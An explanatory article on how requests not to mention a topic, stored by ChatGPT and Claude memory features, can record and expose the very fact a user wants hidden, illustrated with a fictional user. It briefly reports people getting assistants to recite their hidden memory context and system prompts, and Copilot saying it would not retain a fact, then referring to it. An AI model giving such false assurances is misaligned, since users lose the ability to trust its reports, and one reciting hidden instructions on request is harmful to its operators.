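# "Never mention" instructions stored by AI assistants: how they expose what they are meant to hide

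## Why a request not to mention something can record the thing itself

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. Some users give them a never-mention instruction, which is a request not to bring up a topic, event or person in future conversations, such as an illness, a death or a former partner. To keep following it, the system behind the assistant usually has to store something. Anything stored to obey this or any other request to leave something out is a suppression record, and it can state the fact that the user wants left alone.

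Joanne, a fictional user, has a miscarriage in March. She asks an assistant how long the bleeding should last and when she can go back to work, and at the end of the chat she types, "Don't mention my miscarriage." A week later she opens a new chat just to get dinner ideas.

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 users in the United States who had told an assistant something and regretted it. Their categories include reproductive and sexual information, and traumatic experiences. They recruited only people who already had such a regret, so the count doesn't show how common such regrets are. They also asked about forgetting, which requires something different from the system than the silence Joanne asked for.

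### Why the assistant needs a note

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) explains that the language model that produces an assistant's replies keeps no state of its own between exchanges, and that chatting with it does not change its parameters. For every reply, the surrounding software assembles a text, called the context, from the new message and any instructions and earlier messages it includes. Joanne's instruction works in the March chat because it is still in the context. The next week's chat starts with a new context, and if the software includes nothing from the March chat, the model cannot follow her instruction.

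In that arrangement the model could not mention her miscarriage either. Her problem begins when the software carries material from earlier chats into new ones, as the large commercial assistants now do. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* contrasts Claude with memory against a "stateless chat interface". Memory makes an unwanted reminder possible, but it also lets the assistant follow a request not to give one.

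The simplest vehicle is a saved memory: a short note about the user, which the system stores apart from the chats and supplies to the assistant in later conversations. When OpenAI first tested the feature, the software developer Willison (2024) published the instructions that ChatGPT received for it. The model could write whatever it liked to a tool named "bio", and the text would "appear in the model set context below in future conversations". A year later the security blog Embrace The Red, in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, got ChatGPT to print that part of its context. It was a numbered list of dated sentences, along the lines of "The user lives in Seattle". (Models sometimes invent text when asked for such a printout, but the blog checked the result on two accounts.) Joanne's request would fit the format easily. An invented example:

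> [2026-03-14]. The user had a miscarriage and does not want it mentioned.

Such a line is an English sentence, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. The software places it before her question about dinner, and the model generates its reply from the whole text.

Assistants also make notes that nobody asked for. By 2025 ChatGPT was adding a summary of past chats to each new one, which Willison called a dossier in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). When Willison asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign in the background with the name of Willison's home town. A smaller case in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) is closer to Joanne's. The reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT turned that single request into a lasting memory that the reporter doesn't care for lentils. OpenAI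 has also anticipated never-mention instructions. Its *Dreaming*, which introduced a new memory system in June 2026, lists "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences that ChatGPT should carry forward.

Telling a model not to mention a subject may also make that subject more present in the model's internal activity. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told small open models not to mention a concept and discarded every run in which the model named it. They then applied probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a concept is present. Compared with prompts that left the concept out, the prohibition raised the estimate by up to 0.28 at the last position of the text and by up to 0.63 averaged over all positions. Some of that increase is expected because the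 prompt contains the word. But the estimate also rose when the prohibition described the concept without naming it, and the replies stayed measurably closer to the forbidden subject even though they avoided the word. At the last position, however, the effect faded in the deeper layers. It is unclear whether the much larger models behind commercial assistants behave the same way. If they do, Joanne's dinner ideas might avoid the word "miscarriage" but still lean oddly towards iron-rich food for someone recovering.

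### Where the copies sit

Once Joanne has made her request, the fact may sit in five places.

- The original chat, which OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* describes as staying in the account until the user, or a workplace's retention policy, deletes it.
- The suppression record, whether that is a saved memory, an entry in a list of exclusions or some other note. At both companies, deleting the chat can leave the saved memory in place.
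- The memory summary, an overview of what the assistant remembers, which the user can read. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit things that the assistant can still draw on, so a clean summary does not prove that the fact is gone.
- Logs and backups. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. It schedules deleted chats for removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations and for chats that it has already de-identified, meaning stripped of names and other direct identifiers, and detached from the account. Had Joanne uploaded her discharge letter to a workplace account's file library and then deleted it, backups could hold it for up to another 30 days.
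- Data exports, copies of an account's stored content that a user or an administrator can download. Anthropic includes all memory data in them. The company can delete its own copy afterwards, but it has no hold over a file on somebody's laptop.

Deleting one of these copies does not delete the others. Ohrimenko deleted a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's assistant Copilot and also asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, but referred to it in a later exchange because the old chat still contained it.

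Later replies can also reveal a fact without repeating it. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, a user mentions living in Paris and the model acknowledges it. Even after those two messages are deleted, anyone could work out the city from later replies. Ohrimenko therefore defines the set to delete for a message *m*, Dep(*m*), as *m* itself together with Dep(*m′*) for every reply *m′* that the model generated with *m* in its context. This rule also deletes replies that had *m* in their context but made no use of it. In Joanne's case, it would delete the advice about returning to work, which exposes her even though it doesn't contain the word.

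Even that rule covers only what the model derived. *MemCut* (2026), a test of forgetting in assistants with long-term memory, looks at ordinary messages that never state a secret but reveal it in combination. Joanne might have asked about prenatal vitamins in January and about returning a cot in April. Neither message was derived from the March chat, but together they nearly reveal what happened.

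### Suppression and erasure

Erasure means deleting information from every place that holds it, rather than keeping it unused. Data protection authorities faced the tension between the two long before chatbots. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes suppression in *Right to object* as "retaining just enough information" to respect a person's wish not to receive marketing. Its guidance on direct marketing gives the example of a company that phones someone, is asked not to call again, and deletes the number, leaving no record of the request. Some months later the company buys a list that includes the same number and calls again. The ICO treats the second call as a breach that a do-not-contact list would have prevented.

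Suppose the assistant's operator erases everything about Joanne's miscarriage, including her request not to mention it. In September she writes that she is eight weeks pregnant and asks what to expect. The assistant may ask whether this is her first pregnancy, or give the odds of miscarriage week by week. Complete erasure stops the assistant from bringing up her miscarriage, but not from bringing up miscarriage in general. The request "don't mention my miscarriage" could be meant to prevent either, and a user who is worried only about the first needs no suppression record.

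The comparison with marketing is limited, though, because a phone number on a do-not-call list reveals little, while Joanne's entry contains the information she is trying to protect.

Partial erasure is the worst outcome for her, since it can remove the instruction and leave the traces. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how models use sensitive history when nobody has told them to leave it alone. The researchers paired 2,400 everyday requests with invented histories that each contained one marked sensitive disclosure, and had another model score, from 0 to 100, how far each reply drew on the past unasked. Without memory, the scores stayed at 0.3 or below. With memory, they ran from 8.9 to 26.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 51.3 to 83.0 for the three other models. When one user wanted a quiet Saturday to "feel like myself again", an over-reaching reply brought up the user's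 support group and suggested reconnecting with the LGBTQ community. The score counts any unrequested use of the past, including harmless details, so it overstates how often a reply would hurt. The models also responded strongly to a single added sentence asking for restraint, which is the practical reason to keep an instruction in the context.

A very slight connection can trigger a stored note. *PersistBench* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks about documentaries on deep-sea exploration. The word "deep" matches a stored note about a near-drowning and a fear of deep water, and the reply turns into a warning about the phobia. A mention of a library book's due date might be enough to trigger Joanne's note.

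An operator could avoid much of this by keeping health information out of memory, as Claude does unless the user opts in. But that makes an assistant less useful to other people. Seven participants interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) welcomed an assistant that remembered information about their disability or body, because they no longer had to explain themselves every time.

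### What the record adds to the fact

Anyone with Joanne's full chat history can already read about the miscarriage in far more detail than a one-line note contains, but the note makes it easier to find. The March chat may run to several pages among hundreds about recipes and spreadsheets, and she may have mostly called the miscarriage "it" or "what happened". The note states it in one plain sentence. Someone with a million users' memories could also search for "does not want it mentioned" and collect what each of those users most wants left alone, without having to guess any topics beforehand.

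The note also lacks the context of the original chat. The chat might show that Joanne was asking on behalf of her sister or drafting a short story, but a careless summary could turn either into a statement about Joanne. Someone who reads only the note cannot check whether this happened. The note also reveals her attitude to the event. "The user had a miscarriage in March" leaves open whether she talks about it freely. The added request not to mention it shows that she does not, which a blackmailer would find more useful than the date. These risks are inferred from the format of such notes, not from measured harm.

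A vaguer record would reveal less. "Avoid pregnancy topics" might work quite well for Joanne, though it still hints at her health, and EU law gives extra protection to health information.

Vagueness helps much less with a request like "Never bring up my abuser's name", because the model can't avoid the name unless the system stores it. If the abuser shares a first name with one of the user's colleagues, the record also needs a surname or a description of the relationship. The record then identifies a second person, who may never have used the assistant and doesn't know the entry exists, and implies that this person committed a crime. A true accusation could put the user in danger, and a summary that garbles the request could create a false one. Unlike Joanne's record, this one also lets anyone who searches a leaked file for the abuser's full name find the user, even one who signed up under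 a pseudonym. OpenAI's own example, "don't bring up Stan again", is milder because it gives no reason for the request, whereas the word "abuser" does.

### Who might read it

The harm from a stored instruction depends on which of four kinds of reader sees it. Popular Science's *ChatGPT remembers things about you now* raised two of them when ChatGPT's memory feature was new, someone who reads the company's leaked databases and someone who gets into the user's account.

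Outsiders who obtain leaked records could pick out people like Joanne and threaten to expose them. Courts and opposing parties could use the note in ways she never imagined, for instance as evidence about her health in a dispute with her employer. OpenAI makes an exception to its deletion schedule for data that the law requires it to keep. People who share the account, whom Xu and colleagues count among the threats in their design, could learn of a pregnancy she had told nobody about. An abuser in the same house could find their own name and retaliate. Joanne herself might open her memory settings in June to correct a note about lentils and find the sentence about March, the reminder she had asked the assistant to spare her. She can delete the sentence there, but doing so also deletes her instruction not to mention it.

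## ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option and its memory summary

Instead of deleting the sentence about March from her ChatGPT memory summary, Joanne can highlight it and, if her account has the option, select "Don't mention this again". The Decoder, a technology news site, described the option when it launched in June 2026. OpenAI says the option "reduces future references to the information" and does not delete the original source. Joanne can also tell ChatGPT in a chat not to use the information, but that leaves the source in place too.

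"Reduces" is a weaker claim than the option's name. The closest thing to a measurement is OpenAI's test of how well ChatGPT takes personal preferences into account. The June 2026 system scored 71.3%, up from 31.4% for an earlier version, according to All Things How's user guide *ChatGPT's New 'Dreaming' Memory* (2026). OpenAI counts "don't bring up Stan again" among such preferences, but it illustrates the test with a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas. The vegetarian's preference is probably easier to follow because it matters only when food comes up, while a request for silence has to hold in every conversation. A single failure could hurt Joanne.

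All Things How adds that ChatGPT will avoid the detail "unless you explicitly ask about it". OpenAI's current help page has no such sentence. If the guide is right, this exception would suit Joanne, who asked for silence but may still want to discuss the miscarriage one day. However, anyone using her account could also learn about it by asking the right question.

### From a list to a summary

Before June 2026, ChatGPT could have saved Joanne's request as one line in a list of memories. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes a "Memory updated" notice that led to the list, where she could read the line and delete it. But saved memories could become outdated. OpenAI, quoted by the technology site Thurrott, said that a list could contain both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", which made replies less accurate.

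In the newer system, which OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process draws on many past chats and keeps revising what ChatGPT has stored about the user. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The memory summary shows the highlights as prose, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

Some heavy users objected in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. Deltarune complained that an automatic summary can't preserve exceptions and priorities as reliably as items the user chose to save. Another user had treated saved memories as standing rules. When a reply went wrong, this user could usually find and fix the item responsible, and now wanted a way to pin exact memories so that ChatGPT wouldn't rewrite or merge them. A third worried that detailed notes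 about health and medication would shrink to "the user has insomnia and uses sleep medication".

These complaints come from a few people with unusually elaborate setups. They could see that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed, but not whether it had dropped a particular rule. The insomnia example still points to a real risk for Joanne. "The user had a miscarriage and does not want it mentioned" contains a fact and a rule, and shortening it could keep the fact and lose the rule. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives this worry some support. It explains that details drawn from past chats can change over time, and recommends saved memories for anything that ChatGPT should always remember.

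The list of saved memories still exists. Someone who signs as "Mark G." replied in the forum thread that the summary is not intended to replace saved memories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) call the older system "legacy", which one user in the thread took as a sign that it may eventually be removed. Users can switch back to it where the setting is available.

Users on most paid plans also have more room to write their own rules. In July 2026 OpenAI raised their limit for custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies across chats, from 1,500 to 5,000 characters. Joanne could write "Don't bring up pregnancy or babies unless I do" there. That would still be a suppression record, but she would have chosen the wording, which doesn't mention the miscarriage. "Don't mention this again" is quicker to use, but it doesn't let her choose how the system records her request.

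### How ChatGPT might store the choice

Neither OpenAI's help page nor its launch post explains how ChatGPT stores the choice, but the way the summary works suggests that some record of it persists. The March chat stays in Joanne's account, and the background process draws on past chats. If ChatGPT only removed the sentence from the summary, a later update could put it back. To prevent this reliably, the system needs a lasting record that the subject is off limits.

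That sign could be an English sentence like those in the old list, a label attached to an existing entry about the miscarriage, or a line in a separate list of blocked subjects. The label would reveal the least, because a reader would also need the entry it belongs to, whereas a sentence could be understood by itself. ChatGPT might also store nothing and sometimes bring the subject up again, which would be consistent with the word "reduces". OpenAI's help page doesn't say whether Joanne can see a list of her past choices or undo one, or whether a choice lasts beyond the chat it refers to.

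OpenAI has long said that it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details proactively unless the user explicitly asks. It describes this safeguard in *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a set of questions and answers about a year-end recap. But ChatGPT could easily treat a never-mention instruction as an explicit request to remember, because the instruction applies to future conversations. OpenAI also warns on the help page for the current system that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

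OpenAI leaves the new memory off by default in workspaces for healthcare organisations and other regulated workplaces, and tells them not to enter patients' health information when they use it, because its contract for handling such data under US health privacy rules doesn't cover the feature. That exclusion isn't evidence that the feature leaks. A patient like Joanne, typing about herself in a personal account, has no such contract.

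OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as location and dietary preferences, to write more useful web search queries. It doesn't say whether "Don't mention this again" applies to those queries as well as to replies. If it covers only replies, ChatGPT could respond to a request for dinner ideas by searching for meals suited to recovery from a miscarriage, sending that information outside the service without ever mentioning it in the conversation.

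### Deleting the fact instead

If Joanne wants to remove the miscarriage from ChatGPT's memory, she can choose "Delete and turn off memory", which deletes all the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off. It doesn't delete past chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns memory on again. To remove only the miscarriage and keep her other saved memories, she has to delete it everywhere it is stored.

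Suppose she uploaded her discharge letter to ChatGPT's file library and connected her Gmail account, which contains a message from the clinic. The table shows what happens to each copy.

| Where the fact is | After "Don't mention this again" | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | OpenAI doesn't say whether the sentence stays visible | Delete the item |
| Saved memory, if ChatGPT made one | Stays | Delete it in the saved-memory controls; a log may remain for up to 30 days |
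| March chat | Stays | Delete the chat, even if she has archived it |
| Discharge letter | Stays | Delete the file from the library |
| Clinic's email | Stays | Disconnect Gmail; the email remains in Gmail itself |
| Later chats that used the letter or the email | Stay | Delete each chat |

OpenAI says it logs deleted saved memories for safety and debugging, and that deletions can take time to reach every part of the system. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from opening the clinic's message in future but doesn't affect conversations that have already used it, which is the reason for the last row.

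Joanne might also have connected her medical records, which OpenAI has allowed in the United States since July 2026. Since September, new connections have by default let ChatGPT use the records when relevant without asking each time. She would then have to disconnect the records, even though she never typed anything into them.

When a user turns off the "Reference chat history" setting, OpenAI schedules the information it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the chats themselves and any saved memories.

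Finding every copy is harder than deleting one. A Sources panel that may appear below a reply can list the chats, saved memories, files and emails that contributed to it, and Joanne can open these from the panel and sometimes delete them. But the panel appears only after ChatGPT has used personal information in a reply, so she may discover a forgotten copy by being reminded of the miscarriage. OpenAI also says the panel may not show every factor behind a reply.

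The summary doesn't show whether ChatGPT has stopped using a detail, because it can leave out details that ChatGPT still uses. OpenAI says this can happen when a detail is minor or "unsuitable for the summary", but it doesn't define that phrase. A company might reasonably leave a miscarriage out of such a summary.

If Joanne deletes the March chat about her miscarriage but forgets that she asked about prenatal vitamins in January, ChatGPT will have evidence that she was pregnant but none that the pregnancy ended. This could lead to something worse than a reminder. In OpenAI's Singapore example, the system changes a planned trip to a completed one after July. By extrapolation, it might assume around Joanne's due date that her baby had been born, then suggest a first-birthday present a year later. Nobody has reported this failure in a case like hers. The note about the miscarriage that she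 deleted to protect herself would have prevented it.

### Seeing the topic on the settings page

To use "Don't mention this again" in the summary, Joanne has to find and highlight the sentence about her miscarriage. She can avoid this by making the request in a chat. But OpenAI doesn't say that the option hides the sentence, so it may still be there when she returns to correct the note about lentils.

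Axios describes two incidents that suggest how such an encounter might feel. The reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and the picture included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. About a decade earlier, Facebook showed the blogger Eric Meyer an automatic "Year in Review" with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer. Meyer called this "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty". Joanne's situation is milder in one respect, since she opens the page herself and knows it contains personal information. But she might not expect to read about March when she came to fix her dinner preferences. Neither incident involved a memory settings page, so we can only guess how much harm such a page does.

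OpenAI's year-end recap for 2025 doesn't open automatically, so it avoids the surprise Meyer had. But its FAQ lists no way to leave out a single subject except by deleting the memories or chats behind it. A user who opens the recap out of curiosity could find the worst month of their year among its themes.

Hiding the sentence from Joanne would spare her, but it would also stop her from checking it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* recommends reading the memory summary every so often to check it. A wrong assumption made in the background is harder to spot than a wrong fact the user stated, and it may influence later replies. If ChatGPT had mistaken her sister's miscarriage for hers, Joanne wouldn't know to correct the hidden entry, and her health questions might get answers meant for somebody else.

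An instruction can also stay in effect after it stops being useful. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) recounts telling an AI research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful material in the field later began to appear as preprints and company papers, which the tool filtered out for months. There was no error message, because "the only symptom of a rule like that is an absence". Illingworth noticed only after colleagues kept emailing papers that the tool should have found.

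Joanne is in the equivalent situation in September, when she is pregnant again and asks ChatGPT about her care. Her medical history now matters. Axios describes how such history helped an OpenAI employee who asked ChatGPT about vaccinations for a trip. ChatGPT used her earlier lab results to suggest one that a nurse had not, and the nurse agreed it was a good idea. If ChatGPT still follows Joanne's instruction from March, it might leave the miscarriage out of its reasoning, and the reply would look complete. Joanne could fix this if she remembered the instruction.

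Visibility alone wouldn't guarantee that she did. The rule in Illingworth's case was near the top of a file that its author could have opened at any time. Still, users can recover more easily from an entry they have overlooked than from one they cannot see.

OpenAI already offers a compromise between showing and hiding for chats. Since October 2026, some users have been able to lock a conversation, which removes it from the regular history and from search until they enter a PIN or unlock it with their device. Locking the March chat would keep it out of Joanne's sidebar, but it wouldn't remove anything ChatGPT had already remembered from it. A memory summary could similarly show "1 hidden topic" in place of a sensitive entry and display the text only when she selects that line. She could then correct the entry about lentils in June without reading about March, and open the hidden entry in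 September when she needs it. This wouldn't protect the stored text from anyone who obtained it another way, and a partner looking over her shoulder would still see that a topic was hidden.

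## Claude's exclusion notes and its setting for sensitive topics

OpenAI hasn't explained how ChatGPT records a request not to mention something. More information is available about Claude, although the most detailed source is unofficial. In June 2026 a user posted *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), which purports to be a copy of the instructions Claude received at the start of each chat.

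At that time, Claude condensed a user's chats into a memory summary every 24 hours and used it as background for new chats, according to Anthropic, which still documents this older design for the few organisations that use it. Users could steer the summary through a tool named "memory_user_edits", which let Claude view, add, replace or remove numbered notes about what the summary should contain.

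### How a request to forget becomes a note

The posted copy lists phrases that should prompt Claude to use the tool. One of them is "Forget about my divorce". Among the common patterns it also lists privacy exclusions, with the wording "Exclude information about [topic]". The copy doesn't include the note that the divorce request would produce, but a note that followed the pattern would look like this invented one:

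> 4. Exclude information about the user's divorce.

When the user asked Claude to forget the divorce, Claude saved a note that mentioned it. As with ChatGPT's summary, a lasting note can stop the next update from adding the subject again.

The instructions also say that Claude is lying to the user if it agrees to forget something without using the tool. That is a sensible rule, given that Copilot promised Ohrimenko not to retain a fact and later referred to it. But it means Claude can't honestly say "I'll forget that" without leaving a record. The instructions tell Claude to keep notes very concise, which would remove most of the context of Joanne's March chat. They also forbid storing passwords, credit card details and Social Security numbers, but that list doesn't include health information.

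Unlike an instruction not to mention something, an exclusion note controls what goes into the summary, so the model that suggests Joanne's dinner should not see any mention of her miscarriage. However, *The Complete Guide to Claude's memory_user_edits* (Marinoni Moretto, 2025) describes the notes as a separate list that Claude receives alongside the summary. If so, the word "miscarriage" would be in Claude's context at the start of each new chat only because Joanne had asked Claude to forget it.

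Joanne may not have needed a note. The posted copy contains a general rule that Claude must never bring up sensitive or upsetting memories unless the user has mentioned the subject. One of its examples is about a pet that has died. Because the rule is the same for everyone, it reveals nothing about her. It would cover her question about dinner if Claude followed it reliably. It wouldn't do much for someone who no longer wants to hear about Stan, because his name looks like any other friend's, and Claude can't tell that it is unwelcome unless something in its memory marks it.

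### How far to trust the copy

The page carries a warning that its content is unverified, and the person who posted it summarised some parts. Such copies usually come from the model itself, which can make mistakes when reciting its prompt. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, for example, describes a leaked prompt for the same model as "extracted", meaning that somebody got the model to recite it.

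Nobody outside Anthropic can check the memory section against an official text. Anthropic publishes a core prompt for each model, but in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) got Claude to describe conversation-ending rules that aren't in the published prompt. Claude's own explanation was that the software adds further blocks for whichever features are switched on, including memory.

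Anthropic's help pages give firmer support for part of this account. For the older design, *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains that Claude stores imported information as notes called "individual memory edits", which users can review under "Manage edits". Neither this page nor the main help page on memory mentions exclusions.

Marinoni Moretto's guide, written seven months before the copy appeared, gives the tool the same name, the same four commands and the same limit of 30 notes. But the guide lists a maximum of 200 characters per note, compared with 100,000 in the copy, and restricts notes to projects, which are separate workspaces within Claude. Anthropic may have changed both in the meantime, or one of the documents may be wrong. The overlap still makes it very unlikely that a model invented the tool. The June copy is the only source for the divorce example and the exclusion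 wording.

The guide also describes how Marinoni Moretto stored the note "NEVER suggest TypeORM" to steer Claude away from that database software. The note helped, but Claude still sometimes mentioned TypeORM. The guide puts the reliability of such notes at 60–70%, an estimate from one person's software project with an older model. An exclusion note might do better because it affects the summary, before Claude writes any reply.

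### Topic files and the sensitive-topics setting

Anthropic announced a different design on 25 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*. Claude now saves memories during a chat in short files, each on one topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users can read, edit or delete each file in their settings. Claude Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, uses the same files, so something Joanne types in a chat can affect a document that Cowork drafts for her.

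By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects, which Anthropic lists as health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity "and other similar areas". Users can turn on "Include sensitive topics in memory" if, in Anthropic's example, they want Claude to take a gluten allergy into account when it suggests recipes. The setting applies only to later conversations. Each time Claude saves something sensitive, a notice appears above the message box. Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive items on them. If the user declines the notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has already saved.

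Claude does not save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status to memory, even if the user asks it to. It is supposed to tell the user when it can't save something for this reason.

The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* cites David Gewirtz of ZDNET, who objects that someone who is struggling may not find these notices reassuring if a warning appears each time they discuss the problem. Joanne might well feel this way if a notice about her miscarriage appeared just after she had asked Claude not to mention it. But the notice would also be her best chance to catch a mistake in what Claude had recorded.

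Leaked prompts suggest that Claude decides what counts as sensitive partly by following a written list. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the entry on money in two versions of the list. The earlier one ruled out income, debts, financial hardship and similar details. The later one adds exceptions that let Claude store someone's rent or the name of their bank, but not their salary or how much they have saved. Breunig infers that people ran into this part of the rule often enough for Anthropic to rewrite it. A model has to apply such distinctions to whatever users type, and it will sometimes get them wrong.

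### What deleting a chat removes

In the older design, Joanne could remove the miscarriage from Claude's memory summary by deleting the March chat. Anthropic says the summary updated to reflect the deletion within 24 hours, and the posted copy also describes a nightly removal. In the newer design, the memory entry stays after she deletes the chat. Joanne has to find the entry and delete it separately, which she can do only while memory is switched on.

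The older rule was better for people who expect deleting a chat to delete what it contained. The newer one suits people who tidy up their chat history and don't want Claude to forget their job as a result, but it also makes it easier to leave a record behind by accident.

Even the older rule may not have applied to exclusion notes. Marinoni Moretto describes the notes as permanent until the user removes them. If that included notes made in a chat that was later deleted, Joanne could have deleted the March chat and still had "Exclude information about the user's miscarriage" in her list, as the only remaining mention of the miscarriage in Claude's memory. Anthropic doesn't say whether deleting a chat also deleted the notes Claude made in it.

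Anthropic also doesn't say what happened to exclusion notes when it moved users to the new design. Until 9 September 2026, people who thought Claude had forgotten something could export their old memory. Anthropic advised them to paste it back into Claude and highlight the missing part. If the new filter had dropped Joanne's note because it concerned her health, she would have had to highlight the line about her miscarriage to restore it.

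On workplace accounts, an instruction can also expire. If an organisation sets its own retention period for chats, that period can also apply to memory, and Claude's software then deletes entries that haven't been updated within it. Joanne has no reason to update "don't mention my miscarriage", so the request could be deleted. Anthropic says the software can also delete parts of an entry and keep the rest. If she mentioned a follow-up appointment in May, the medical details might be newer than her request for silence and remain after it is deleted.

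An employer can also block her access to an entry. In August, an organisation that switched memory off deleted all its members' entries. By November, switching memory off kept the entries, which still went into data exports, but members could no longer see or delete them.

### When the filter blocks the instruction

Suppose the newer design had been in place in March and Joanne had left the sensitive topics setting off. At the end of the chat she types, "Don't mention my miscarriage." The miscarriage is health information, so Claude shouldn't save it. But her request contains the same information, so a filter based on subject would reject both the fact and the request not to mention it.

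Anthropic's help page explains how Claude treats sensitive facts, but Anthropic doesn't document how it treats an instruction to avoid mentioning one. The leaked entry on money has exceptions for rent and budgets but none for requests to leave a subject alone, and Breunig doesn't quote the entry on health. Claude might save the instruction as a preference, save a vaguer version such as "avoid pregnancy topics", or save nothing. Anyone with a new account could test this by giving Claude such an instruction and checking the resulting topic files, but the next revision of the prompt might change the result.

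Saving nothing about a miscarriage would often be harmless, because Claude would have little to bring up. But the filter may block the sad part of a story and let the happy part through. Suppose Joanne told Claude in January that she was turning the spare room into a nursery. Claude could easily save that as a home project, because it is meant to remember everyday details such as ongoing projects. It would not save her miscarriage in March, which is health information, so it would have no record that the project had ended. In April it might ask whether she had chosen a colour for the walls. This example is an inference from Anthropic's published categories, not a reported case.

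Claude can also find the March chat through search. On paid plans, it can search past chats when the user asks, and this feature has its own switch. Anthropic designed Claude not to search chats in which it has used a linked bank account, but describes no similar exception for chats about health. If Joanne asked Claude to find an old conversation about going back to work, the results could well include the one from March.

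She could turn on the setting for sensitive topics so that Claude would store her instruction not to discuss one event. But the setting covers all sensitive topics, so she would also be allowing Claude to save information about her health, religion and politics. If she later turned it off, Claude would remove the sensitive items, probably including her instruction.

Less obviously, leaving the setting off could lead Joanne to make more copies of a sensitive fact, even though the filter is meant to limit them. If Claude saves nothing, she may have to repeat her request whenever a chat gets close to the subject. Each repetition puts the miscarriage into another chat, which stays in her account until she deletes it.

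Joanne also might not find out that Claude hadn't saved her request. Anthropic promises that Claude will tell the user when it declines to save something in a category it never stores. For sensitive topics, Anthropic describes only a one-time notice, which Claude shows the first time it declines to save something. If Joanne had already seen that notice in February because of a gluten allergy, she might not see another in March. Claude could promise not to bring up the miscarriage, but the promise would last only as long as the chat.

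The dilemma is harder for information that Claude won't store even if the user opts in. A user who has overstayed a visa might ask Claude never to mention their immigration status. If the filter also applies to instructions, the user can't set a lasting boundary in their own words. But if the wrong person read a note such as "never mention that the user has no visa", it would put the user in far more danger than an unwanted reminder would. Refusing to store the note is probably right for this user, as long as Claude tells them it hasn't been stored. The choice is less clear for Joanne, who might reasonably accept some risk of exposure to avoid being asked about a nursery.

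Anthropic could write an exception that lets Claude save requests not to mention sensitive subjects. Claude would then no longer lose these requests, but saving them would create records of the subjects the filter is meant to keep out, unless Claude stored the requests in a form that reveals less.

### Moving memories to another assistant

Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* notes that Anthropic added an import tool in March 2026, which users can use to bring their preferences from another assistant. Willison (2026) pointed out that the feature "is a prompt": the user pastes a request written by Anthropic into the old assistant, copies the reply and pastes it into Claude. The tool doesn't connect Claude to the other company's systems.

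The prompt tells the old assistant to list every memory it has stored and anything else it has learned about the user from past conversations. The list starts with instructions about how to respond, such as "never do Y", followed by personal details, including name, location, job and family. The assistant is told to preserve the user's own words where possible, include the date it saved each entry, and put everything in one easily copied block. It is also told not to "summarize, group, or omit any entries".

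If Joanne sent this to ChatGPT, part of the reply might look like this invented example:

> [2026-01-09] - Name: Joanne. Works as a bookkeeper.
>
> [2026-03-14] - Don't mention my miscarriage.
>
> [2026-05-02] - Don't bring up Stan again.

A single message now lists the things she asked the assistant not to mention, in her own words and with dates, next to her name and occupation. Before that, a reader would have had to search through her memories and chats to find them. The prompt works just as well for someone who has borrowed her unlocked laptop and has no plans to switch.

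Moving the memories also creates more copies of them. ChatGPT lists them in a new chat in Joanne's old account, and Anthropic suggests that users may also want to save the list as a file. Claude then extracts the key information and stores it as memory entries. A button labelled "See what Claude learned about you" opens a chat in which Joanne asks Claude what it has just learned. None of this deletes the original memories from ChatGPT.

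Her instruction might not reach Claude's memory. Anthropic warns that imports are experimental and that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work. If the sensitive-topics filter also applies to imports, it could drop the line about the miscarriage, but the move would already have created several other copies of it. The old assistant's list may also be incomplete. The prompt asks that assistant to confirm that nothing is missing, but its confirmation is the only evidence the user has.

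Anthropic tells users that they can customise the prompt to exclude sensitive information before importing. That is good advice, but if Joanne adds "leave out my miscarriage", she has typed the fact into another chat. "Leave out anything about my health" would avoid that. She could also delete the line from the reply before pasting it into Claude, although the full reply would still be in her ChatGPT history.

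Whichever way she does it, she leaves out the instruction along with the fact. That may be fine for the miscarriage if nothing else in the list hints at a pregnancy. It works less well for Stan, who might also appear in an entry about a shared flat or a holiday, which would move to Claude without the request not to bring him up.

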